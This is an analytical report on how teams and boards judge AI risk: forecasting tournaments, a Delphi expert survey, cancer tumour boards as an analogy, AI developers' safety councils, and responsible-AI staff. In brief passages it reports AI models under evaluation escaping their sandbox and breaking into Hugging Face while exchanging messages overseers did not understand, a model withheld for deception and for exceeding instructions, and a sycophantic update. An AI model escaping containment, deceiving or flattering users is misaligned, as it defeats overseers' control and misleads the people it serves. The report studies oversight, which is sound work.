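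A team may still agree on what to do when its members' risk estimates differ. One sceptic told the researchers that the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as for a 25% chance. If a company's rule is to delay any release with more than a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the two groups' estimates of 0.12% and 20% both require a delay. If the limit is 1%, the estimates lead to opposite decisions, and the company has to deal with the disagreement about the risk.

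### How the forecasts have fared

The tournament included short-term questions partly to find out whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions, the first whose answers became known.

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. For three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The two groups shared a bias, like the second team in the example above. Averaging their figures gives about 17%, which is less accurate than the specialists' forecast alone.

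Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, which is a large gain, but it did not clearly beat the rule that continued the trend. Despite this overall improvement, the median did not correct the common error about AI.

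The scores did not settle the argument about long-term risk, because accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about catastrophe. Most of the questions from the adversarial collaboration cannot be answered until 2030.

More recent evidence also counts against the slower forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies had overestimated it only slightly. Someone can predict the speed of progress correctly and still misjudge its dangers, but several of the sceptics' arguments relied on slow change.

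Experts and superforecasters now agree more about broader harms. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. The experts gave a catastrophe a much lower chance, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

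### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A much larger panel has since compared AI risks in anonymous rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They asked about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Assuming organisations and governments took no extra precautions, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% when the panel assumed pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

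These figures look hard to reconcile with the other panel's 0.3% by 2030. Much of the difference may come from how catastrophe was defined, since Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

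Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This kept out uninformed guesses, but it also meant a different panel judged each risk. If environmental specialists are more easily alarmed than transparency specialists, environmental harm will look worse than lack of transparency even when it is not. The panels also had no outsiders to correct a bias that their members shared.

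The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their exact order means little.

In a separate question, everyone saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, though only 26.8% of the experts chose it, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the panel shared some priorities but was far from a consensus. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity, possibly because people worry differently about risks outside their own expertise.

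Saeri and colleagues do not show whether people from different fields, such as lawyers and engineers, judged the risks differently. They describe the panel by region, gender, type of organisation and the risks that members knew about. The data are public, so others could compare judgements by area of expertise, a rough substitute for training. A better design would have a random sample of outsiders rate each risk alongside specialists in that risk.

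### Harms without a common unit

People can also disagree because they care about different things. A doctor may measure harm in deaths, an economist in money and a lawyer in violations of rights. Saeri and colleagues had to put all of these harms on one scale to rank 24 risks.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
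| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Any such table contains value judgements. Taken literally, the bottom of the "substantial" level equates one death with a loss of $1 million, while the bottom of the "catastrophic" level equates it with $100,000. The researchers did not intend to put a price on lives, and they warn that the entries at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest, for instance, that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. But two experts who expected the same events could give different ratings if one considered the deaths and the other the financial losses.

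The scale also had no place for harm to AI systems themselves, so some experts were unsure how to apply it when they rated the risk to "AI welfare". When later asked who should address that risk, experts disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to people. The researchers left the AI welfare ratings out of their main charts and cautioned against reading the low scores as a sign that experts thought the issue unimportant.

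Saeri and colleagues distinguish between factual and moral disagreement. Who is exposed to a risk is largely a factual question that better evidence could settle, while who should be responsible for it is largely a moral one. One expert compared AI to a knife and argued that users should bear more responsibility than the makers of general-purpose AI. Another thought the "upstream" companies were the best place to intervene. These experts could agree on how a harm happened and still disagree about who should be held responsible.

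The averaging identity can't be used here because there is no agreed true value t. Suppose a medical system would prevent 20 deaths a year but expose the private records of 50,000 patients, and a doctor and a privacy lawyer both accept those figures. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctor scores the case for release at 9 and the lawyer scores it at 1. On another team, both people score it at 5 because they don't know how many records would leak. Both teams average 5, but the first needs someone to decide how much privacy to give up to save a life, while the second needs more testing.

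A team can keep these questions apart by first estimating the number of deaths and exposed records, with members making private estimates before and after discussion. Members then say separately how much weight they would give each harm, and the team reports the range of those weights instead of an average. If release looks wrong under every weighting, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the answer depends on the weights, whoever has the authority, such as an executive or a safety board, should decide after seeing who disagreed and why.

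## Safety boards and expert councils

Many organisations send a disputed risk to a standing board. Hospitals have long used such boards for cancer. At a tumour board, several kinds of specialist meet regularly to review patients' cases and recommend treatments. *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment*, a recent review, lists the usual core members as a surgeon, a medical oncologist, a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist. Doctors call these boards multidisciplinary, but they are closer to interdisciplinary teams because the members have to agree on one plan.

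Researchers have followed tens of thousands of hospital patients to see whether interdisciplinary boards help. There is no comparable evidence for any AI developer's safety board, so the hospital studies are the best place to start.

### Whether cancer boards save lives

The strongest evidence for tumour boards comes from the west of Scotland, where hospitals in Greater Glasgow introduced multidisciplinary teams for breast cancer in 1995 and hospitals in neighbouring areas did not. Kesson and colleagues (2012), whose study appears in the synthesis *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care*, compared 13,722 women across these areas. Breast cancer mortality in Greater Glasgow was 11% higher than in the neighbouring areas before the change and 18% lower afterwards, so it fell by about 26% relative to those areas (0.82 ÷ 1.11 = 0.74).

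Comparing neighbouring areas is a strength, because new drugs and better screening would have reached both groups. But the areas were not chosen at random, and a health service that reorganises its cancer care may also send more patients to its best surgeons.

Keating and colleagues (2013) found little benefit from tumour boards in US veterans' hospitals. They asked 138 medical centres whether they had tumour boards, then compared the centres on 27 measures of care and survival. Seven measures differed at the usual threshold of p = 0.05, some favouring centres without boards, and only one difference remained after a correction for the number of tests. Chance would produce one or two differences in 27 tests. They thought that boards might have no effect, or that the effect might depend on how a hospital runs its board and who attends.

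A large Chinese study supports the second possibility. In *The Improved Effects of a Multidisciplinary Team*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) examined the records of 16,354 women who had breast cancer surgery at one Shanghai hospital. They classed the boards as well-organised or disorganised by which professionals attended, how they presented information and how long they discussed each patient. They matched each patient who had a board with a similar patient who did not. Only the well-organised boards were associated with longer survival. A hospital with good attendance and long discussions may do other things well too, which could explain the longer survival, but the result suggests that the existence of a board is not evidence that it works.

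Haward, Amir and colleagues (2003), in *Breast cancer teams*, looked more directly at team composition. In a random sample of 72 English teams with 548 members from six core disciplines, clinical performance was better in teams with a larger share of specialist nurses and in teams with a higher workload. If practice explains the workload result, a board that reviews only four AI models a year will be at a disadvantage.

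### Why the survival figures mislead

Most studies of tumour boards compare patients whose cases went to a board with patients whose cases did not, or compare a hospital before and after it set one up. The differences can be large. *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* describes a study of oesophageal cancer in which five-year survival rose from 10% to 52%, and deaths from surgery fell from 26% to 5.7%. However, the study had only 144 patients, the hospital introduced a specialist team along with the meetings, and the later patients benefited from several years of medical progress.

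Comparing patients from the same period creates another bias, because patients must live long enough to reach the meeting. Suppose 100 people receive a diagnosis and 20 die before any board could discuss them. Of the other 80, half go to a board, and three-quarters survive the year whether they go or not. The board group then has a survival rate of 75% (30 of 40). The comparison group includes the 20 early deaths, so its rate is 50% (30 of 60), and the board appears to raise survival by 25 percentage points even though it had no effect.

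Doctors may also send boards the patients they still have hope for. The 2021 review *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* includes a study by Chen and colleagues in which 44% of the board's patients were alive after five years, compared with 17% of the others. Among patients whose treatment was intended to cure them, the rates were 65% and 41%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In another hospital's study, people with the most advanced breast cancer lived for a median of 13.6 months if a board had discussed them and 19.4 months if it had not. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.059), but it is consistent with doctors sending the hardest cases to the board.

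Some hospitals find no statistically significant difference in survival between patients whose cases go to a tumor board and those whose cases do not. At the centre studied in *Higher number of multidisciplinary tumor board meetings per case*, average survival was 65 months with a board and 57 without (p = 0.606). According to the paper's title, more frequent meetings lead to better results, but patients who live longer also have time for more meetings.

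Studies of AI developers' safety boards would face the same difficulties, for instance if a company sent only its most dangerous models to its board.

### How often a board changes the plan

Counting how often a board changes doctors' plans is much easier. Two American studies did this for patients who had come from elsewhere or were referred by other doctors. *The Impact of Tumor Boards on Breast Cancer Care* reports the breast cancer figures, and *The effect of multidisciplinary team care on cancer management* reports the others.

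| Cancer | Reading or diagnosis changed | Treatment plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Breast (149 patients) | 45% of scans, 29% of tissue reports | 52% |
| Bladder | 23% | 44% |
| Kidney | 17% | 36% |
| Testicular | not given | 29% |

These large numbers show that boards are more than a formality, but not that every change was an improvement or that the mix of specialists produced it. When a radiologist on the board reads a scan differently from the first radiologist, the patient gains from a second opinion that a panel of radiologists could also have supplied. The mix matters when the new reading leads the surgeon to plan a different operation, and the studies don't distinguish between these two cases.

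Doctors seem to carry out most of what boards recommend. According to *The data scientist as a mainstay of the tumor board*, doctors carried out nearly 90% of the recommendations made by a chest cancer board in Munich. If that rate held at the breast clinic in the table, about 47 of every 100 patients would have received a different operation because of the board. The high rate is not surprising, because the surgeon who will operate usually sits on the board, helps to form the recommendation and has no product to launch. Doctors who depart from a recommendation may have a good reason, such as a patient who refuses chemotherapy.

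An AI developer could likewise publish how often its safety board recommends a change and how often the company makes it. A board that never changes anything may be reviewing models that staff have already made safe, or it may be approving whatever it is given. The reasons for each decision would help distinguish the two.

### What a safety board needs besides members

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of such a board into five questions: what its responsibilities are, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has. Only the third question is about membership. For a release decision, the most important properties are who sits on the board, what evidence they receive, and whether they can stop the release.

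OpenAI has several bodies that differ on all three. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* gives the first review of dangerous capabilities to a Safety Advisory Group. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI promises "a diversity of perspectives" but names no disciplines. The group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and it may ask outside experts in a field such as biology for an opinion. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards. The group cannot "filibuster", because the chief executive or the designee makes the final decision and can do so without it.

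The group's remit is also narrow. The framework tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement risks, and it covers only harms that are, among other things, measurable and either instantaneous or irremediable. Lonely users' gradual dependence on a chatbot would be hard to fit into that definition, so adding a psychologist to the group would probably do little to address it.

Above it is the Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) describes a panel of four with the authority to halt a release. The article quotes its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who told the Associated Press that the panel could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". In 2024 the other members were Paul Nakasone, a retired general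 who had led US Cyber Command; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, would join.

Kolter considers the effects of chatbots on mental health part of the committee's remit, but none of the five people named above is a clinician. OpenAI's clinicians sit on its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it set up in October 2025. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* lists the members' fields as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy use. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* adds that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make".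 Power over a release therefore lies with the committee rather than with the people who have the most relevant training on psychological harm.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reports a plan for a later, more specialised "Frontier Risk Council" that would start with experienced cyber defenders. If the company recruits only from that field, the council will be a homogeneous team, which may suit the task of judging cyberattacks.

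Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft has said that the board reviewed GPT-4, among others. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board finished reviewing it. Campbell was concerned about the precedent, though she did not think the model posed a huge risk, because a company that skips a review when little is at stake may do so again when the stakes are higher. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) covers release decisions for its generative AI separately from its "sensitive uses" programme, which reviews uses that could, for example, injure people or affect their legal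 rights.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions about dangerous capabilities. They could ask for outside opinions and had to share their conclusions with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. That same year, Google DeepMind described two internal groups, a Responsibility and Safety Council led by senior managers and an AGI Safety Council led by the company's chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. The AGI Safety Council makes recommendations on safety measures.

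| Body | Members | What it sees | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | People whom the chief executive or a designee appoints | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Recommends |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit | Company safety information, and more on request | Can delay or halt |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Eight specialists in mental health and human-computer interaction | Company briefings | Advises |
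| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board (2021) | The two companies | Capabilities of the most advanced models | Reviews before release |
| Anthropic's process (2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Decide |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (2025) | Internal group under Shane Legg | Risks from very advanced AI | Recommends |

OpenAI's committee is the only body in the table that is formally independent of the chief executive and has the power to stop a release. Its independence is partial, because most of its members have also been directors of the company it oversees.

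### Whether the evidence reaches the board

There is some evidence that OpenAI's committee uses its power. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, why, or out of how many.

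The same report questions how much the committee can find out. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them with oversight. The most serious test so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In May, OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages but had not understood what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee before the attack.

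If nobody told the committee about the unusual agent activity, its membership made no difference, because a panel with a psychiatrist, a virologist and a judge would not have known about it either. A director with a background in computer security might have asked about such activity without waiting for a report, but Nakasone already had that background.

Boards depend on staff who write the reports and are willing to include bad news. Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October 2026. They had worked on safety and alignment until OpenAI dismissed them the week before. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. The letter is weak evidence of how other staff felt, because the three are parties to a dispute and mostly defend their own conduct.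 If they are right, though, the boards will see less than they used to, even if their formal powers stay the same.

It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Outside experts could give a board another source of evidence, but OpenAI promises less of this in its newer rules. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, the company "may solicit and obtain" outside input. The Safety and Security Committee oversees material changes to the framework, but OpenAI's legal department runs the process. The older framework still applies, and it also leaves most outside review to the company's discretion.

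### Google's council and Axon's board

Schuett and colleagues note that several ethics boards have failed. Two of the best-known failures are useful because the boards were quite varied.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI and other new technology. It included an economist, a philosopher, several computer scientists, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed a petition against James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

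Google's council was one of the most interdisciplinary boards that any AI developer had assembled, but it never reviewed anything, so it provides no evidence on whether such a board finds more risks. The argument was about whose values deserved a place on the council, which a mix of disciplines does not settle. Google had also given the council no formal power, so members who faced public criticism for joining had little to gain by staying.

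Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an advisory board from 2018 with experts on policing, civil liberties, law and technology. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

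The board's composition was nearly the same in 2019 and 2022, and it gave a clear warning both times. Axon followed the first warning but overrode the second. The company had become less willing to listen, probably because of the killings in Uvalde. The members' only real power, which a board can use only once, was to resign in public, and that seems to have worked.

### The well-being council and the erotic chat feature

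In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversation to adults. He did so without first telling his own staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had just introduced its well-being council, and briefed the members on the feature, known as "adult mode", in January 2026.

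Every member reportedly opposed AI-written erotica, arguing that it could make users emotionally dependent in an unhealthy way and that minors would find a way to access it. One member cited deaths among ChatGPT users and warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI did not drop the plan at that point. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says that after the *Journal*'s report, a spokesperson described the coming feature as able to write smut rather than pornography. It would produce text but no explicit images, audio or video. Those limits did not address the council's worry about dependence, which concerned conversation. OpenAI had by then postponed the launch but maintained that adult mode was still coming.

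The company's figures supported the council's other objection. Its age-detection system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and The Decoder puts the number of under-age weekly users at about 100 million. If the error rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have had access, and even a 1% error rate would have let in about a million.

In late March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff and investors, age-detection failures, and a wider retreat from risky consumer products.

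OpenAI stopped the feature, but it is hard to say how much the council influenced that decision. The members objected in January, and OpenAI was still planning a launch weeks later. The company changed course after the dispute became public and investors joined the critics. The council may have supplied the arguments that others then used, or OpenAI might have made the same decision for commercial reasons without the council.

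The case is fairly encouraging about the composition of expert councils. People trained in mental health recognised a risk of dependence that OpenAI's age checks could not have fixed, and they seem to have explained it clearly. But OpenAI's own staff also objected, so the specialists may not have been alone in seeing the danger. The case also shows the limits of a council's authority, because a unanimous vote by OpenAI's chosen experts did not bind the company. OpenAI consulted them three months after its chief executive had made the promise publicly, when saying no had become more embarrassing.

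### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

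This looks like the process that advocates of safety boards want. Testers looked for a serious fault and found it, and the company gave up a launch. Yet the public accounts contain no sign that a mix of disciplines made the difference. Testing a model for deception is mainly a job for machine-learning researchers, and a team from that field alone could do it well. The testers did have a numerical result, an agreed threshold, and a senior manager willing to apply it.

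OpenAI had strengthened that authority shortly before. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which has to take place before staff can use such a model internally. If a model fails a blocking test, somebody has to justify going ahead, whereas advisers who object to a feature have to persuade an executive to stop.

Circumstances had also changed since April 2025, when OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it had paused some work on models because of safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough to make a slowdown unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second incident in the autumn would have been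 very expensive, so the tests may have had more influence than they would have had in April 2025.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI prevented a harm or withheld a useful product because its tests were too strict. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but objects that the choice was "seemingly unilateral". A company could use the same discretion to release a model. Jackson also argues that a private company should not have the responsibility for such decisions.

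Adult mode and GPT-6.1 Astra differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of authority. Adult mode was a feature with a slow, disputed harm, while GPT-6.1 Astra was a model with a measured fault. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer should turn its experts' objections into tests wherever it can. The well-being council could have set limits on how many minors might get through the age check and on how much signs of dependence might rise during a small trial with adults. OpenAI could have made the launch conditional on meeting both limits. This would have given the council some of the power that the alignment testers had, without a vote on the release.

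### When a company may rightly overrule its advisers

Experts on a particular harm are not necessarily good judges of a whole decision. A psychiatrist who treats people in crisis sees the people a product has hurt and seldom meets those who enjoyed it. Altman argued for adult mode by saying that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and psychologists have no special authority on the value of that freedom. The feature might also have helped some adults, such as people whose disabilities make relationships difficult. A company that gave each group of specialists a veto would probably release very little, because almost every product creates some risk in somebody's field.

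Unanimity among such advisers is also weaker evidence the more alike they think. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 20% chance that a feature will do more harm than good, and each of eight cautious advisers would object to 90% of harmful features and 50% of beneficial ones. One objection raises the chance of net harm to 31%. Eight objections, if reached independently, would raise it to over 96%. But if the eight advisers always agree, their objections count as only one, and the chance stays at 31%. OpenAI's council was presumably somewhere between these extremes, since psychiatrists and specialists in human-computer interaction have overlapping but different expertise.

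This argument has limits, because executives also see one side of a decision more clearly than the other. Revenue appears in their accounts every quarter, while a user's growing dependence does not. And the advisers' objections were partly factual. A company has a much better case for overruling its experts on how to weigh a harm than on whether the harm will occur. Whether minors will get past an age check doesn't depend on one's views about adult freedom, and OpenAI's own error rate supported the council's objection.

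A more varied council could reduce the problem. If OpenAI had included a specialist in sexual health, a civil liberties lawyer and some adults who wanted the feature, the members might have split. A split would have been less dramatic but more useful, particularly if each side had explained what would change its mind. If such a group had still rejected the feature unanimously, the executive in the example would have had much more reason to stop.

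Cancer boards handle a similar conflict by having specialists recommend a treatment that the patient, who bears the consequences, can refuse. In an AI company, the executive who overrules the board bears few of the consequences, and the users who do bear them have no part in the decision. That is a reason for a body such as the Safety and Security Committee to make the final decision when advisers and executives disagree, and to publish its reasons. Its members, or at least its staff, would need to understand the harm well enough to recognize when the advisers were exaggerating.

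## Policy and responsible-AI teams inside developers

Engineers make choices about a model every day for months, while a safety board may discuss it for only an afternoon, so many developers employ people to look out for harm during development. These people may be lawyers, social scientists or engineers, and their job titles mention policy, ethics, fairness or responsible AI. Their position in the company partly determines what they can achieve.

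### Three places to put a specialist

Suppose a company spends 12 weeks giving its chatbot a long-term memory. In week 2, the engineers decide it will store everything users say about their health and relationships. A psychologist at the company would worry that the chatbot could use these details to keep lonely people talking.

If she belongs to a separate policy team that reviews finished work, she learns of the decision in about week 11. She can ask for a warning, a rule about what the chatbot may say, or a later launch. Changing what the chatbot stores would mean rebuilding part of the product. The engineers are responsible for that fix, and their deadline is a week away. Being separate from them does let her be blunt, because her own manager doesn't depend on the launch.

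If she works inside the engineering team, she hears about the plan in week 2, when changing it takes an afternoon. She can help design an alternative, and the team that made the choice is also responsible for fixing it. But she reports to the product manager, and she may not know that another team plans to use the same memories for advertising. After a few years among engineers, she may also start to overlook the same risks they do.

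A company can instead keep its specialists in a central team and appoint representatives in other teams. The representative, an engineer with some extra training, notices the plan in week 2 and asks the psychologist, who replies in week 4. The engineer can then get the design changed, and the central team can turn the answer into a rule for every product. This works only if the representative recognises the problem. It also leaves unclear who is responsible for the fix, because the engineers may assume the central team is dealing with it, while the central team assumes the representative is.

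### What staff told researchers

Most of the evidence on these jobs comes from interviews. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Fifteen of the 17 had some formal responsibility for ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people from 19 organisations. Ten had studied social science, eight computer science, seven law or policy, and one economics. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, four of them with people who worked in machine learning but not on ethics. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews, workshops or both with 23 people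 from 17 companies.

These studies are several years old, and companies have since changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that awareness had grown and the work had become more professional, but staff still lacked training and support from their organisations.

### Hearing about a product too late

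People interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, and everyone then scrambled to correct it before launch. Reviews at the idea stage went better because suggestions could still shape the product. Late reviews also make it hard to propose the simplest remedy, not using AI, because the team has already spent months building the feature. Several interviewees recalled features for which the company should not have used AI at all.

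Rakova and colleagues found that companies most often acted in response to bad publicity or regulators. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model due for release. At a workshop on the findings, several groups proposed giving people at many levels, from employees to board members, a veto that nobody could overrule. This would give power to specialists who have none, but it could easily block too many good products. If 100 people each had a veto and independently misused it on 1% of good products, together they would block about 63% of those products.

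Specialists also arrive late because there are too few of them to review every product. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He also said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, which is doubtful, since academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. But the shortage of reviewers is a real difficulty. If a company has 1,000 launches a year and each review takes one person two days, five reviewers who each work 220 days can cover only 550 launches. Putting specialists inside the engineering teams would avoid the queue, but the company would have to hire many more of them.

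### Persuasion in place of authority

Most engineers and product managers told the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues that they were happy to help. Getting them to change a product was harder, because the ethics staff usually could not require it. The staff worked out who had influence on each team, avoided messaging engineers too often, and avoided loaded words such as "fairness". One presented herself as someone who would help make a better product. The staff sometimes gave up on teams that showed no interest, even though those teams' products may have needed the most attention.

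A data scientist interviewed by Deng and colleagues worked at a company that had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, so their team added the checklist's questions to a privacy form that everyone already had to complete before a launch. The tactic worked because it relied on the privacy team's authority. The data scientist doubted that it could last, and wanted senior leaders to give fairness work its own resources.

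Staff spent much of their time explaining things to colleagues from other disciplines. Engineers tended to judge a model by its output, while designers and product managers thought about what users would experience. One product manager used regular team meetings to have both groups examine the model's false alarms and misses and what these would mean in use. Others wrote glossaries and guidebooks, sometimes in their spare time. Most of the companies did not count such work in annual performance reviews. Of the 26 people in Rakova and colleagues' study, 11 did responsible-AI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs.

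Relying on persuasion also exposes people to personal risk. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he had started the ethics work because he had no protection and expected to have to blow the whistle if something went wrong. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

Newer studies of single companies have found both resistance and cooperation. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve one organisation's templates and checklists, but found that the more pressing problem was staff who saw no reason to use them. The study drew on observations of internal meetings and formal interviews with five people. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a company's AI governance officer ran a workshop with eight colleagues, and senior managers supported the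 changes that followed. The officer was also the lead researcher and could not promise full anonymity, so participants had some reason to soften any criticism.

### Product metrics and reorganisations

Technology companies judge many employees by numbers such as revenue, clicks or monthly users. A specialist who prevents harm may lower those numbers and has little evidence of the benefit, because nobody can count the people a product would otherwise have hurt. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a lot of it.

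The standard of proof could be very high. A doctoral student who had interned at a large company told Ali and colleagues that his job was to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw strong enough evidence, and the company's data systems did little to support this research.

Some specialists responded by producing numbers of their own. A product manager in Deng and colleagues' study began scoring features from 1 to 10 on how well their developers had explained them and analysed their fairness, because engineers dislike low scores. Another said that such figures made it much easier to talk to data scientists but left out much of what fairness means. Using scores is often worthwhile despite this loss, since a company can set a threshold and delay a launch if the score falls below it. But engineers may then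 improve the score without helping the people it was meant to protect.

Frequent reorganisations undo some of this work. The same intern had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects the company had already tried. This is a weakness of placing specialists inside engineering teams, where their influence may depend on a few colleagues and a sympathetic manager. If the company moves those people to other teams, the specialist has to start again. A rule that every product needs a review before launch is more likely to survive a reorganisation.

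### What interviews cannot show

These accounts agree across many companies, which makes the difficulties credible, but they don't show how common the difficulties are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews may overrepresent people who were keen to talk because they had a frustrating experience, and may miss some of the most serious cases because the people involved weren't free to discuss them.

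Nearly all the interviewees were also on the same side of the disagreements. When a specialist says that a product manager ignored her, the manager might reply that her concern was minor or mistaken. Researchers cannot tell who was right without knowing the details of the product and what happened to its users.

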